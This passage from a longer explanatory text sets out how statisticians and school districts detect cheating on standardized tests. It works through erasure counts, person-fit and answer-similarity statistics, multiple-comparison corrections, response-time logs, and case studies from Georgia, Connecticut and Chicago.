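The share of erasures that go from wrong to right is still useful alongside the count, provided there are enough erasures. In the State of New Jersey's analysis of its 2008 tests, the statewide share was about 58 percent. One school had a share of 74 percent, but on only 31 erasures. If each erasure were an independent draw, the share in a batch of 31 would typically vary by about 9 points, so 74 percent is unremarkable. Another school had a share of 85.5 percent on 911 erasures, where the typical variation would be less than 2 points. New Jersey's analysts dismissed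 most of the schools with high shares and few erasures, and recommended a closer look at the school with 911.

Georgia's reviewers also look at how the erasures are distributed among the students. One fifth-grade mathematics class of 22 had 90 wrong-to-right erasures, 6.7 standard deviations above average. One student had made 59 of them and the other 21 had made 31, about 1.5 each, and the office dropped the case. In another school the rule flagged four classes at 6.4 to 8.8 standard deviations above average, but each consisted of the same one student, so a normal curve was useless for judging them. At most 38 percent of the student's erasures in any subject went from wrong to right.

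Psychometricians have proposed an erasure detection index that handles some of these cases. It compares a student's results on the questions with changed answers to what one would expect from the student's other answers. In its simple form, the index is

(R − E − ½) / S,

where R is the number of changed answers that ended up right, E is the number one would expect, and S is the standard deviation of that number. The half is a small correction for working with whole numbers. Suppose a student changed eight answers, all eight ended up right, and her untouched answers suggest that she has an even chance on each question. Then E is 4, S is √(8 × 0.5 × 0.5) or 1.41, and the index is 2.5. One can add up R and E over a class to get a class-level test. In the first version of Room 12, 30 changed answers ended up right. If the five students changed 34 answers in all and had an even chance on each,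 E is 17, S is 2.92 and the class index is 12.5/2.92, or 4.3.

The girl who marked the wrong line has a much lower index. Of her 30 changed answers, 23 ended up right. If she normally gets three quarters of such questions right, E is 22.5 and her index is exactly zero. Children who recheck everything should also score near zero, because their changed answers should be right about as often as their other answers. The index works less well for very strong students, who are expected to get nearly every changed answer right anyway, and for sheets where an adult has changed so much that few of the student's own answers remain.

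These measures don't detect a teacher who reads out the answers or drills a class on leaked questions, because the children then mark the right bubble the first time. A school in the clear band may still have cheated in one of those ways.

### Six Georgia schools in summer 2008

Before the statewide screen, Georgia ran a smaller audit that started with score gains. Fifth graders who had failed the spring 2008 test could take another over the summer, and 2008 was the first year schools could count the summer results toward their federal targets. The average school's mathematics score rose by 16.4 points between the two tests. Six schools had gains at least 3.5 standard deviations above that average, according to the Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *Comprehensive Audit Report* (2009).

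The office asked the Georgia Center for Assessment, at the University of Georgia, to scan the six schools' answer sheets and those of 1,986 comparison students who had also failed in spring. The center's staff saw many erasures by eye that the scanner had missed. They made the settings more sensitive, and the scanner still found fewer than they had, but it treated both groups alike. For mathematics they found:

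| School | Gain in points | Erasures per student | Wrong-to-right per student | Students with extreme counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atherton | 75.7 | 21.72 | 15.19 | 32 of 32 |
| Burroughs-Molette | 57.2 | 11.04 | 7.04 | 15 of 23 |
| Fair Street | 53.8 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0 of 25 |
| Adamsville | 48.4 | 4.31 | 1.77 | 5 of 26 |
| Parklane | 44.9 | 14.54 | 8.92 | 21 of 26 |
| Deerwood | 41.2 | 6.59 | 3.44 | 11 of 32 |
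| Comparison students | 16.4 (state) | 2.05 | 0.75 | 94 of 1,986 |

The office dropped Adamsville because few students there had extreme counts, meaning at least nine erasures or at least four from wrong to right, the 98th percentile among the comparison students. It also dropped Fair Street, which had the third-largest gain but almost no erasures. An audit based on gains alone would have treated Fair Street like the other schools. Fair Street had also met its federal target in spring, so it had less reason to cheat.

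At the other four schools, the office and the state's teacher-licensing body interviewed staff. Teachers said the children had not seemed to change many answers, but Atherton averaged 22 erasures per child, which suggests that somebody made the changes later. Other children's results also suggest that excellent summer teaching does not explain the gains at three of the schools. Deerwood and Parklane each taught children from several other schools in the same summer classes as their own pupils, and the visiting children's gains were at or near the state average. Atherton used the same scripted lessons as 157 other summer sites in its county, none of which had comparable gains. The office concluded that at all four schools someone with access to the materials had changed answers after testing. It recommended voiding the scores but named nobody.

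The center also made a weaker argument from the correlation between total erasures and wrong-to-right erasures, which was 0.97 in the six schools and 0.80 in the comparison group. It took this to mean that the changes were consistently correct. But the correlation only shows that students with more erasures also had more wrong-to-right ones, and Fair Street's was 0.93. The share of erasures that were wrong-to-right is more informative. It was about 70 percent at Atherton and 37 percent in the comparison group.

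Glynn County's lawyer was convinced that an adult had changed answers at Burroughs-Molette but could not identify the person. Atlanta's superintendent, Beverly Hall, rejected the finding about Deerwood. She said that an outside investigator had found no evidence, that nobody had admitted anything and that the school had no motive. She also said that the office had miscalculated Deerwood's gain and that the correct figure was 39.2 points, or 3.3 standard deviations above average, which was below the cutoff for the audit. Even if Deerwood's gain was too small to trigger the audit, that would not explain why a third of its students had extreme erasure counts.

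Both schools that the office had dropped appeared again in the 2009 screen. Adamsville was on the severe list with 27.8 percent of its classes flagged, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia schools on state's severe list*. Fair Street, apparently the same school under a longer name, had 13.9 percent flagged, according to the Gainesville Times' *Gainesville CRCT investigation spurs a local look*. These results don't show that anyone at either school tampered with the 2008 tests, but they do show that an audit of one grade's summer answer sheets could rule out little.

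### Stratfield, Connecticut

In 1996 the Fairfield, Connecticut, school district combined an erasure count with a supervised retest. The district's Stratfield School had won two national awards, and its composite scores on the Iowa tests had been at or above the 98th percentile from 1990 to 1992. *Whodunit?* (Lindsay, 1996) recounts that administrators looked through the answer sheets of 153 third and fifth graders to find out what other schools could learn from Stratfield. They noticed many erasures and sent the sheets to the test publisher, Riverside.

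Lavoie reports in *Blue Ribbon School Suspected Of Rigging Superior Test Scores* that students at Stratfield had changed 9 percent of their answers, three to five times the rate at the other schools. Riverside found that 89 percent of the changes were from wrong to right. No grade at the comparison schools had more than 69 percent.

The principal, Roger Previs, explained the erasures by saying that his students were taught to review and correct their work. A lawyer with a child at the school objected that Riverside had not compared Stratfield with other high-performing schools, whose students would presumably make better corrections. The objection is reasonable in principle, but the district had begun by comparing Stratfield with the two schools ranked closest to it.

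A retest can check Previs's explanation, since children who have learned to review their answers should review them again. On March 21 the district retested students at Stratfield and two other schools under strict supervision. Stratfield's scores fell by as much as 10 points on some sections, and its erasures no longer differed from those at the other schools. Riverside declared that tampering had "clearly and conclusively" occurred.

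However, FairTest's *CT Cheating Case Reveals Test Mania* reports that one investigator suggested Stratfield's erasures and corrections were nearly as frequent as before on the parts of the retest that repeated a January subtest. FairTest campaigns against heavy use of standardized tests, and it didn't name the investigator or give the numbers. If the account is accurate, it supports the principal's explanation, although students might also have behaved differently because they had seen the questions before.

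Connecticut's state crime laboratory then examined the sheets for signs that an adult had marked them. Children's pencil strokes tend to vary from bubble to bubble, while adults' are more regular. The examiners studied the strokes under a microscope, looked for indentations in the paper and tried to tell whether two pencils had been used on one sheet. They found adult fingerprints, but many adults had handled the sheets, and the laboratory could neither prove tampering nor rule it out. The publisher of Connecticut's state test compared Stratfield's 1994 and 1995 sheets with those of the district's eight other elementary schools. It also found considerably more erasures at Stratfield, and a higher share of them from wrong to right.

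According to The Spokesman-Review's *Principal Suspended For Cheating*, an eight-month investigation found Previs responsible, and the school board then voted 8–1 to begin termination hearings and suspended him without pay. He had passed a lie detector test, and the parents in the auditorium booed the vote.

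## Person-fit, answer-similarity and computer-log statistics

Erasure counts miss a teacher who reads out the answers. Researchers and testing companies look for that kind of cheating with other statistics, based on students' final answers and scores. They developed most of these statistics to catch students who copy from one another, but when a teacher gives twenty children the same answers, all twenty look as if they copied.

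### Answers that do not suit the student

A person-fit statistic measures how well one student's pattern of right and wrong answers suits that student's total score. Jacob and Levitt's check for classes that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong is a simple relative. The best-known version is l_z, the standardized log-likelihood. It starts from item response theory, a family of models in which each student has an ability θ and each question i has a curve Pᵢ, the probability that a student of that ability gets it right. If Xᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the log-likelihood of the whole answer sheet is

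l = Σ [Xᵢ log Pᵢ + (1 − Xᵢ) log(1 − Pᵢ)].

It is low when many improbable things happened. To get l_z, one subtracts the value of l that the model leads us to expect and divides by the standard deviation, which comes to

l_z = Σ (Xᵢ − Pᵢ)wᵢ / √[Σ wᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)], where wᵢ = log[Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ)].

Suppose a girl in Room 12 takes a ten-question test. She has an 80 percent chance of answering each of five easy questions correctly and a 20 percent chance on each of five hard ones. If she gets four easy questions and one hard one right, l_z is 0. If she gets two easy ones and three hard ones right, her total is still five, but l_z is −3.2. In the second case, six of her ten answers were unlikely, each with a 20 percent chance of occurring. About 64 in 10,000 honest students would give six or more such answers. The bell curve, which is a poor approximation for such a short test, puts the figure at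 only about 8 in 10,000.

A second difficulty is that nobody knows the girl's ability. The software estimates it from the same ten answers, so the estimate suits them a little too well, and l_z comes out too close to zero. Tom Snijders published a correction in 2001. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, derives it in a simpler way, by replacing the variance under the square root with

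Σ wᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) − Var(θ̂) × (Σ Pᵢ′wᵢ)².

Var(θ̂) is the variance of the ability estimate, and Pᵢ′ is the slope of the question's curve at that ability. For the girl in Room 12, the easy and hard questions cancel out and the correction is zero, but it matters more for a student who is strong relative to the test. If she had a 90 percent chance on five questions and a 60 percent chance on the others, the standard deviation would fall from 1.54 to 1.03 under the simplest of these models, and an l_z of −1.4 would become −2.1 after correction.

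Sinharay then simulated honest students, 1,000 groups of 1,000 for each test length, and counted how many the statistics flagged at a nominal rate of 1 percent. With the most common way of estimating ability, the corrected statistic flagged 1.7 percent on a 12-question test and 1.3 percent on a 72-question test. His preferred version, which uses a different ability estimate and drops an unnecessary adjustment to the average, flagged 1.2 and 1.1 percent. These are good rates, but they depend on the model describing honest students correctly. He recommends using person fit only alongside seating charts, video or interviews.

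Person-fit statistics work best when a weak student has received help with some hard questions. If the teacher corrects almost everything, the answer sheet looks like a strong student's and fits well. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* (2025) shows that l_z is by construction most sensitive to random answering. A child who fills in bubbles at random, or marks every answer one line too low, may therefore look more suspicious than one whose teacher gave them three answers.

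### Two sheets that agree too often

An answer-similarity statistic measures whether two or more students agree on more answers than chance and ability explain. The idea goes back to the 1920s, when researchers counted the wrong answers that two students shared and compared that number with the number shared by randomly chosen pairs. Modern versions calculate how often each pair should agree.

The most widely studied is ω, which the psychometrician James Wollack proposed in 1997. Let M be the number of questions on which two students gave the same answer, and let πᵢ be the probability that the suspected copier would have chosen the other student's answer to question i without copying. Then

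ω = (M − Σ πᵢ) / √[Σ πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)].

The πᵢ come from a logit much like Jacob and Levitt's, with the student's estimated ability in place of background and other scores.

Suppose Ana and Ben, two students in Room 12, take a 40-question test. Given Ben's ability, he has an 80 percent chance of matching Ana's answer on 20 of the questions and a 30 percent chance on the other 20. He should match her on 16 + 6, or 22, questions. The variance is 20 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.21, or 7.4, so the standard deviation is 2.72. If they agree on 33 questions, that is 11 more than expected, and ω is 11/2.72, or 4.0. On a bell curve, the chance of at least that much agreement between honest students is about 1 in 37,000.

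The generalized binomial test avoids the bell curve by calculating the exact distribution of M. One adds the questions one at a time. After question i, the chance of x matches is

fᵢ(x) = πᵢ fᵢ₋₁(x − 1) + (1 − πᵢ) fᵢ₋₁(x),

since the pair either had x − 1 matches already and agreed on this question, or had x and disagreed. For Ana and Ben this gives 1 in 27,000 for 33 or more matches. The test usually also treats both students' answers as uncertain, so that πᵢ is the sum, over the options, of the chance that Ana picks the option times the chance that Ben does. This is a better description of what a cheating teacher does, because neither child is the source of the answers.

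*A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2014) proves that if the πᵢ are known, flagging pairs with a large M detects copying more often than any other rule based on M with the same false-positive rate, whichever questions the copier copied. But M is only a count of matches, so Ana and Ben get the same ω whether their 33 matches include 13 or all 20 of the questions on which agreement was unlikely. Dennis Maynes's M4 statistic recovers part of the lost evidence by counting matching right answers and matching wrong answers separately. Each question can produce a right match, a wrong match or no match, and M4 measures how improbable the pair's two counts are together. Shared wrong answers usually weigh more, because two students who both know the material will agree on right answers anyway.

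None of these statistics detects light cheating well. Ben's average chance of matching Ana honestly is 55 percent, so each answer he copies adds only 0.45 expected matches on average. If he copies ten answers, a quarter of the test, M rises by about 4.5, or 1.7 standard deviations, which is too small an increase for a careful district to act on. A teacher who corrects different questions for each child also creates less agreement than one who corrects the same block for everybody.

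To see how often honest pairs get flagged, Romero and colleagues used national exams that Colombian fifth and ninth graders took in 2009. They matched 100,000 pairs of students from different examination rooms, who could not have copied from each other, and applied a threshold that should flag one pair in 1,000. Across the 12 exams, the exact version of ω that takes one student as the source flagged between 1.28 and 1.61 pairs per 1,000. The bell-curve version flagged between 0.52 and 1.07. Of the versions whose error rate they found acceptable, it detected simulated copying best. That ranking comes from one-way copying between two students, so it may not hold for a teacher's tampering.

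The index also varies with supervision roughly as expected. Flagged pairs were mostly rarer where government staff proctored the exam than where schools did it themselves. The share of flagged pairs also fell sharply from May, when all students took the same subject at once, to October, when only a third of them did, except in ninth-grade language. Romero and colleagues caution that the schools in these groups may have differed in other ways.

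### Three hundred pairs in one classroom

A class of 25 has 300 pairs of students (25 × 24 / 2). If a district checks them all and flags any pair whose answers would be so similar by chance less than 1 time in 1,000, an honest class has about a one in four chance of at least one flag, and 1,000 honest classes will produce about 300 flagged pairs.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false flag in a class at 5 percent, the district would flag a pair only if its probability is below 0.05/300, or 1 in 6,000. Ana and Ben, at 1 in 27,000, are still suspicious. But if the district had searched all 300,000 pairs in 1,000 classes, the threshold would be 1 in 6 million and they would not be flagged. The threshold is stricter because a large enough set of honest answer sheets will contain pairs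 as similar as theirs. If a classmate had reported Ben for copying from Ana before the district ran any tests, the district would be making only one comparison and wouldn't need a correction.

For 300 comparisons, the Šidák correction sets the threshold at 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/300), or about 1 in 5,850. It is exact when the comparisons are independent. *Investigating the existence of social networks in cheating behaviors in medical students* used it on 7,403 Portuguese exams. The courses averaged 247 students, and an exam taken by that many has 30,381 pairs to compare. With that many pairs, either correction will miss most real copying.

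Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a less severe rule in 1995. One sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which

Pᵢ ≤ (i/m) × p*,

and then flags that pair and every pair before it. This aims to keep the false flags to a share p* of all flags, on average, instead of preventing any false flag at all. Suppose ten pairs in a class of 25 each have a probability of 1 in 1,000. Bonferroni flags none of them. Benjamini and Hochberg's threshold for the tenth pair is 10/300 × 0.05, or 1 in 600, so their rule flags all ten. A teacher who lightly corrects many sheets would leave many moderately similar pairs, which is the kind of evidence that Bonferroni wastes.

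Colombia's testing agency doesn't use similarity statistics to accuse individual students, but if more than 60 percent of the students in a room come under suspicion, it makes the whole room retake the exam under stricter surveillance. Romero and colleagues apply this rule and report a high proportion of rooms above the threshold in May and far fewer in October.

All of these corrections start from the model's matching probabilities, which are probably too low for an honest class whose students share a teacher. Suppose shared teaching raises Ben's chance of matching Ana by five percentage points on every question. He should then match her on about 24 questions, but the model's estimate is still 22. If the same is true of all 300 honest pairs in the class, the expected number of pairs past the 1-in-6,000 threshold rises from 0.05 to about 0.5. Dividing by 300 doesn't correct this, because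 the error is in the model's probabilities.

The pairs also overlap, with one odd student belonging to 24 of the 300, so false flags tend to come in clusters, which a district takes as a sign of a cheating teacher. Romero and colleagues point out that Benjamini and Hochberg's guarantee assumes the honest comparisons are independent. Their error rates don't show how much this matters, because they deliberately took the two students in each honest pair from different rooms. A fairer test would use honest pairs from the same room, but that requires knowing that nobody in the room had cheated. A district could get closer by comparing a suspected class with classes that used the same curriculum and were tested under outside proctors.

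Testing fewer pairs can also reduce the number of false flags. Uçar and Doğan (2026), in *Detecting suspicious persons in multiple-choice tests*, simulated groups of 150 students taking a 30-question test, in which weak students copied 10, 40 or 60 percent of a neighbor's answers. They ran ω and the generalized binomial test directly, then again after a first stage that screened for suspicious students. In the two-stage version, they compared suspicious students only with the students sitting in front of or beside them. The screens included l_z and the Kullback–Leibler index, which measures how far apart two estimates of a student's ability are, for instance from an earlier test and the current one.

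The two-stage method wrongly flagged fewer students than ω alone. ω alone wrongly flagged 1.85 percent of students, or about three in 150, in the condition where its error rate was lowest. Screening first with l_z lowered that rate to 1.0 percent, with a corrected l_z to 0.7 percent, and with the Kullback–Leibler statistic to practically zero. The Kullback–Leibler screen followed by the generalized binomial test also had the highest detection rate in every condition.

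These results are probably better than the statistics would achieve in real schools. The software that set the Kullback–Leibler cutoff is for cases whose true status is already known, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but impossible in a school. Apart from the copying, the simulated students answered independently, so the simulation included no honest classes whose answers looked alike because they shared a teacher. The seating rule doesn't help against a teacher, who can change the answer sheets of two children at opposite ends of the room.

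### Gains that are too large to believe

A district that has no item-by-item answers can still look for improbable gains. The plainest method is a regression, which predicts each student's score from the previous year's score and perhaps background characteristics:

predicted score = a + b × (last year's score) + c ×.

The difference between a student's actual and predicted scores is the residual. A class with an average residual of r̄ over n students gets the statistic

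z = r̄ / √(τ² + σ²/n),

where τ is the standard deviation of the differences between whole classes and σ is that of the individual students within a class. Unlike a plain ranking of average gains, this formula allows for class size.

Room 12's gain was 13 points above the city's average, or two standard deviations, given a typical standard deviation between classes of 6.5. Suppose the 6.5 is for classes of 25 and combines a class-level standard deviation (τ) of 6 with a student-level one (σ) of 12.5 (36 + 156/25 is 42, the square of 6.5). Room 12 has only five students, so its standard deviation should be √(36 + 156/5), or 8.2, which makes its z 1.6. About one in 18 honest classes of that size would do as well.

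Bayesian growth models go a step further and estimate how much of the gain would persist if the class were large. They assume that the true class effects follow a bell curve around zero and pull each class's result toward the middle by the factor

τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

The factor is 0.85 for a class of 25, so an excess gain of 13 points becomes 11.1. For Room 12 it is 0.54, so the same gain becomes 7.0. The model also gives a probability for any claim about a class. For example, the chance that the true excess is more than 10 points is 68 percent for the class of 25 and 23 percent for Room 12.

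Such a sentence is easier for a school board to understand than a z-score, but it depends on the assumption of a bell curve. If a few classes cheated heavily, the true distribution has a long tail, and a model that assumes a bell curve will shrink the estimates for those classes toward everyone else's. *Towards Robust Prediction and Classification of Cluster-Specific Effects in Hierarchical Linear Modeling*, a 2026 conference paper on ranking schools, found that whether a school falls above or below a meaningful cutoff depends on the model, and that this shrinkage can hide violations of the bell-curve assumption.

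Checking for large gains can detect any kind of cheating that raises scores enough, including leaked questions and extra time. But Jacob and Levitt's simulations showed that it misses a teacher whose cheating makes a disastrous year look ordinary.

A dispute at Brown University in spring 2026 shows what comparing each student's scores on two exams can add. The economist Roberto Serrano gave 86 students a take-home midterm, and they averaged 96 out of 100. He suspected that many had used AI, so he held the final under supervision. The 59 students who finished the course had averaged 95.7 on the midterm and averaged 48.8 on the final. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, examined how the students' order changed as well as how far their scores fell. Lower effort, nerves or a harder final should lower most scores by similar amounts,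 so students who did better on the midterm should generally still do better on the final. They calculated that the correlation between the two exams should then be roughly 0.4 to 0.7, but it was 0.06.

To check that this wasn't chance, Topaz and Bahl used a permutation test, which shuffles the final scores among the students many times and compares the real pairing of midterm and final scores with the shuffled ones. The real pairing looked no different, although the test would have detected a correlation of the expected strength more than 90 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the midterm had not measured what the final measured, but it doesn't prove cheating, because a final on quite different material would also have removed the correlation. Topaz and Bahl also stress that the scores cannot identify any individual. The test would be weaker in a school class of 25, but it would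 distinguish two kinds of drop that look the same in the class average.

### What a computer records instead

When students take a test on a computer, the log can record every answer they selected, in order, with the time. An investigator can then count wrong-to-right changes without worrying about smudges, and can see whether somebody made them after the children went home. The erasure detection index, which has a small correction for whole numbers, still applies. Sinharay and Johnson (2016), in *Three New Methods for Analysis of Answer Changes*, report that the index often flags too many honest students without the correction and misses more cheating with it.

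Response times are new evidence, which paper tests never provided. A common model treats the logarithm of the time as following a bell curve, so that for each question

z = [log(actual time) − log(expected time)] / s,

where the expected time depends on the question and on the student's usual speed, and s is the question's standard deviation. Suppose a student should need about 60 seconds for a hard problem and s is 0.5. If she answers it correctly in six seconds, z is −2.3/0.5, or −4.6. One quick answer could be a lucky guess, but a run of quick correct answers to hard questions suggests that she had seen them before. This is the best hope of catching a teacher who drills a class on leaked questions, although such a teacher could tell the children to wait a minute before answering.

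Response times also help detect copying. Gorney and Wollack (2025) extended answer-similarity statistics to include how long two students took on each question. In simulations and an experimental data set, the new statistics kept false alarms near their nominal rate in most conditions and were on average much more powerful than the existing statistics. *R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times* describes free software that runs one person-fit test on a student's answers and another on the response times, then combines them.

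Some of the older methods work poorly on adaptive tests, which choose each question according to the student's earlier answers. Two neighbors may see almost entirely different questions, which leaves few shared questions on which to count matching answers for ω. Person-fit statistics also become less informative. An adaptive test aims for questions that the student has about a 50 percent chance of getting right, and at exactly 50 percent the weight wᵢ is log(1), which is zero. Such a question adds nothing to l_z, because a right answer is no more surprising than a wrong one.

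### Long tests in Chicago, spring 2018

By 2018 Chicago had moved grades three to eight to an adaptive computer test without a time limit. The stakes were similar to those of the old Iowa test, and teacher evaluations partly depended on the new test as well. The Chicago Board of Education Office of Inspector General's *Administration of CPS High-Stakes Test, Grades 3–8* (2020) reviewed the logs of spring 2018. Nationally, the average reading or mathematics test took between 58 and 71 minutes, depending on the grade. In Chicago many took much longer:

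| Time taken, compared with the national average | Tests | Share of all 320,561 tests |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 times | 82,824 | 25.8% |
| At least 3 times | 24,269 | 7.6% |
| At least 4 times | 7,448 | 2.3% |
| At least 5 times | 2,388 | 0.7% |

Some long tests are to be expected when a test is untimed and the stakes are high. Neither a careful child nor a teacher whose evaluation depends on the result has a reason to end the test early. Students with disabilities, who may have a right to extra time, did not cause the pattern and were less likely than others to have long tests. But one fifth of the tests that took at least three times the national average came from 3 percent of schools, which would be about 15 schools.

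Pauses are harder to explain. A proctor could pause the test so that a student could go to the bathroom, and when it resumed, the computer replaced the question on the screen with another of similar difficulty. The same thing happened if a student left a question unanswered for 25 minutes. The replacement was meant to keep children from looking up an answer during the break, but it also let them get rid of a hard question. If a student has an even chance of getting each question right and swaps once whenever she gets one she can't do, she will get 75 percent right on average instead of 50.

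About 4 percent of tests, just over 12,000, had five or more pauses. The share was 1.7 percent in third grade and 7 percent in seventh and eighth, where results could affect high school admission or graduation. One fifth of the tests with that many pauses came from about eight schools, or 1.7 percent of schools. The inspector general's office interviewed 20 students and 10 teachers, nearly all from schools with unusual results. Some said that proctors in a few classrooms had paused tests to let students skip hard questions, and others described students who let the clock run out on purpose.

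The office also compared each student's gain with those of Chicago students who had taken the same test and started from the same score. It called a gain unusually large if it was at least two standard deviations above average. Citywide, only 1.9 percent of tests met that standard, slightly fewer than the 2.3 percent expected under a normal distribution. But among tests that took between five and six hours, 7.6 percent had unusually large gains, and the rate was higher still above six hours. Unusually large gains were nearly 2.5 times as common as average on tests with five to nine pauses, and four to five times as common on tests with ten or more.

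Chicago's school administration objected that gains and test length were not correlated across the whole system. That objection and the office's finding can both be true. By a rough calculation, tests longer than five hours account for about 400 of some 6,000 unusually large gains, too few to change a citywide correlation much. Gregory Cizek, a measurement expert whom the office consulted, defended its approach, arguing that a correlation would hide the relationship at the extremes.

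The relationship still doesn't explain why the gains were large. A child who works for six hours may be trying harder than the national sample did, in which case the answers are her own but the comparison with national norms is unfair. The pauses look more suspicious, since a few minutes' rest shouldn't teach anyone mathematics, but diligent students may also take more breaks. Telling effort from cheating would require knowing what happened during each pause, and the data file didn't record who proctored the test or who paused it, separate proctors' pauses from time-outs, or show how many days a test had taken.

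The office sustained no individual case of cheating. It wrote that it lacked the resources to investigate a significant number of the unusual tests in depth, and that tightening the rules would be a better use of money. It recommended setting time limits, recording who proctored each test, and barring mathematics and reading teachers from being the only proctor for students whose scores counted in the teachers' evaluations. The school system agreed to all its recommendations.

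The company that supplied the test had suggested retesting students whose tests were too long or had too many pauses. It could not tell the office how long was too long, because it had not researched the question. The office also doubted that the schools could manage many retests so close to the end of the school year.

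## Choosing which classrooms to retest

In spring 2002, Chicago's school district could afford to retest no more than 120 classrooms, but Jacob and Levitt estimated that roughly 200 cheated each year. They had estimated only the total, so nobody had a list of the 200. Any list long enough to include most of the cheating classes would also include many honest ones. The district had to decide which suspected classes not to retest, and whether to use some of the 120 retests on classes nobody suspected. In 2018, the city's inspector general raised a different limit, doubting that schools could manage many retests so late in the year.

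### How Chicago chose before 2002

Perlman's 1985 audit compared whole schools, 23 suspect ones and 17 others. One teacher's cheating may barely change a school's average. For example, if one of a school's 20 classes falls 16 points on a retest, the school's average falls by only 0.8 points. The Chicago Reporter wrote that when Jacob and Levitt found signs of cheating in a school in the 1990s, they typically found them in only one classroom. Perlman's audit was therefore better suited to catching a principal who tampered with everyone's answer sheets than a single cheating teacher.

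The comparison schools were not a random sample either. The magazine Chronicles describes them as "above suspicion". Perlman had picked some of the suspect schools partly for unusual score increases. The comparison schools probably lacked such increases, so regression to the mean may explain part of the gap between the two groups. Neither group was typical of the city, so the audit could not measure how common cheating was.

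Until a few years before 2002, the district retested roughly 100 classes a year, chosen at random, plus any class that faced a credible accusation. Retesting random classes shows how ordinary classes do on a retest, but it finds few cheaters. With 200 cheating classes among almost 7,000, a random sample of 100 should include about three, and a teacher who cheated every spring could expect to be picked about once in 70 years.

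A large drop is also weaker evidence against a class picked at random. Suppose a retest produces a large drop in 90 percent of cheating classes and 5 percent of honest ones. If about 3 percent of all classes cheat, only about a third of the randomly chosen classes with large drops would have cheated.

The district then began to focus on the classes with the largest gains. According to the Reporter, staff reviewed results item by item for classes whose students had averaged two years' growth in one year, then retested the suspicious classes along with a random sample. (Jacob and Levitt mention only large gains as a reason for retesting in these years.) Staff retested about 120 classes at 100 schools each spring, mostly in the grades where the promotion rule applied.

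Choosing classrooms by their test score gains misses teachers whose cheating makes a terrible year look ordinary, and it repeatedly selects the best honest teachers. One principal complained that the district had audited the same teacher three years in a row and confirmed the high gains each time. He asked why nobody had congratulated the teacher, and Philip Hansen, the district's chief accountability officer, apologized.

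Hansen also said that students rarely did as well on the retest, because it did not count for them and the visiting staff sometimes upset them. This makes a moderate drop hard to interpret in a class with a huge gain, which should lose some points through regression to the mean anyway. Retesting a random sample of classes helps account for the lower effort, but most of those classes had ordinary gains, so their scores should regress less.

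### The five groups

Arne Duncan, who ran the district by 2002, had read the two economists' work and invited them to help choose that spring's classes. They divided the retests into five groups:

| Group | Large gain from 2001 to 2002? | Suspicious answer strings? | Predicted change on the retest | Classes retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely cheaters | Yes | Yes | Big drop | 51 |
| Bad teachers suspected of cheating | No | Yes | Big drop | 21 |
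| Anonymous tips | Varies | Varies | Big drop if the tip was true | 4 |
| Good teachers | Yes | No | Little change | 17 |
| Random classes | No | No | Little change | 24 |

The 21 classes with suspicious answer strings and ordinary gains were included to catch teachers who had cheated to hide a bad year. Four other classes qualified as suspects only because of tips, which were independent of the statistics. Four is too few to show how often the statistics miss a cheater whom colleagues have noticed.

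The remaining 41 classes were controls, and the two kinds of control rule out different innocent explanations. Let e be the number of points that honest classes lose through lower effort or a harder second form. Let r be the extra loss from regression to the mean in a class with a large gain, and let c be the loss from cheating. The expected drops are then:

- e for the random classes
- e + r for the good teachers' classes
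- e + r + c for the most likely cheaters

If a district compared the suspects with large gains only to the random classes, the difference in their drops would include both the effect of cheating and the drop expected after any unusually large gain. A school could argue that cheating caused none of it. Subtracting the good teachers' drop instead leaves the part due to cheating. For the suspects with ordinary gains, the random classes are the fairer comparison, because those suspects had no unusually large gain to lose.

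In mathematics, the good teachers' classes closely matched those of the most likely cheaters, with gains of 28.8 points against 30.0, but in reading they had gained much less (20.6 against 28.8). If honest classes lose a fifth of their excess gain, as in the example of Room 12, the classes suspected of cheating in reading should lose about 1.6 points more than these controls even if no one cheated.

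Luck can also bias the subtraction. Lucky guesses raise a class's score, and they also let students who missed easy questions get hard ones right, which is one of the signs that made a class a suspect. An honest class with suspicious strings may therefore have been luckier on the day than a good teacher's class with the same gain, and so have a larger r. But the effect is small. Chance typically moves the average of a class of 25 by about 1.6 points, so even a very lucky class is unlikely to score more than 4 or 5 points above its proper level.

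Controls took up 41 of the 117 retest places, or 35 percent. The district could have used those places to check 41 more suspects, and Jacob and Levitt note that many of the classes left out looked equally or nearly as suspicious. Even if all 76 suspects had cheated, 124 of the estimated 200 cheating classes would have gone unchecked.

Each randomly chosen control class took either reading or one of the three mathematics sections, so the controls made up a fifth of the classes but only 24 of the 316 tests that Jacob and Levitt analyzed. This saved testing time but left too few scores to report reading and mathematics separately for the control group. The district also saved time on suspected classes by generally not retesting reading in a class suspected only in mathematics, and by retesting the four classes named in tips only in reading.

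### Choosing without next year's scores

Jacob and Levitt had to choose the classes before the next year's scores existed, so they dropped the second term of SCORE, leaving it to depend only on the size of this year's gain. Room 12, at the 98th percentile, would get 0.96 whether its students kept their gains the following year or lost them. Jacob and Levitt conclude that the 2002 selection was biased toward classes with large real gains, and that its false positives were probably concentrated among those classes.

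The same gap probably affected the answer patterns, because each student's answers could be predicted only from earlier scores and background. A child who had learned a lot since the previous spring would give better answers than predicted, so a well-taught class could look suspicious.

Jacob and Levitt saw a sign of this bias in the retest, where math gains in the classrooms of the most likely cheaters were still above the city's average after the drop. They doubt the alternative explanation, that good teachers cheat more often, because their earlier work had found cheating concentrated in the weakest schools and classrooms.

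### From a list to a set of classrooms

The economists did not use a fixed cutoff for the suspects or for the good teachers. A suspected class generally had to be in the top few percent on suspicious strings for at least one subject test. To count as a most likely cheater, it typically also had to be in the top few percent on gains. They sometimes relaxed these cutoffs when several of a class's subject tests looked odd. To find schoolwide cheating, they also added some classes that qualified only because other classes in the same school did.

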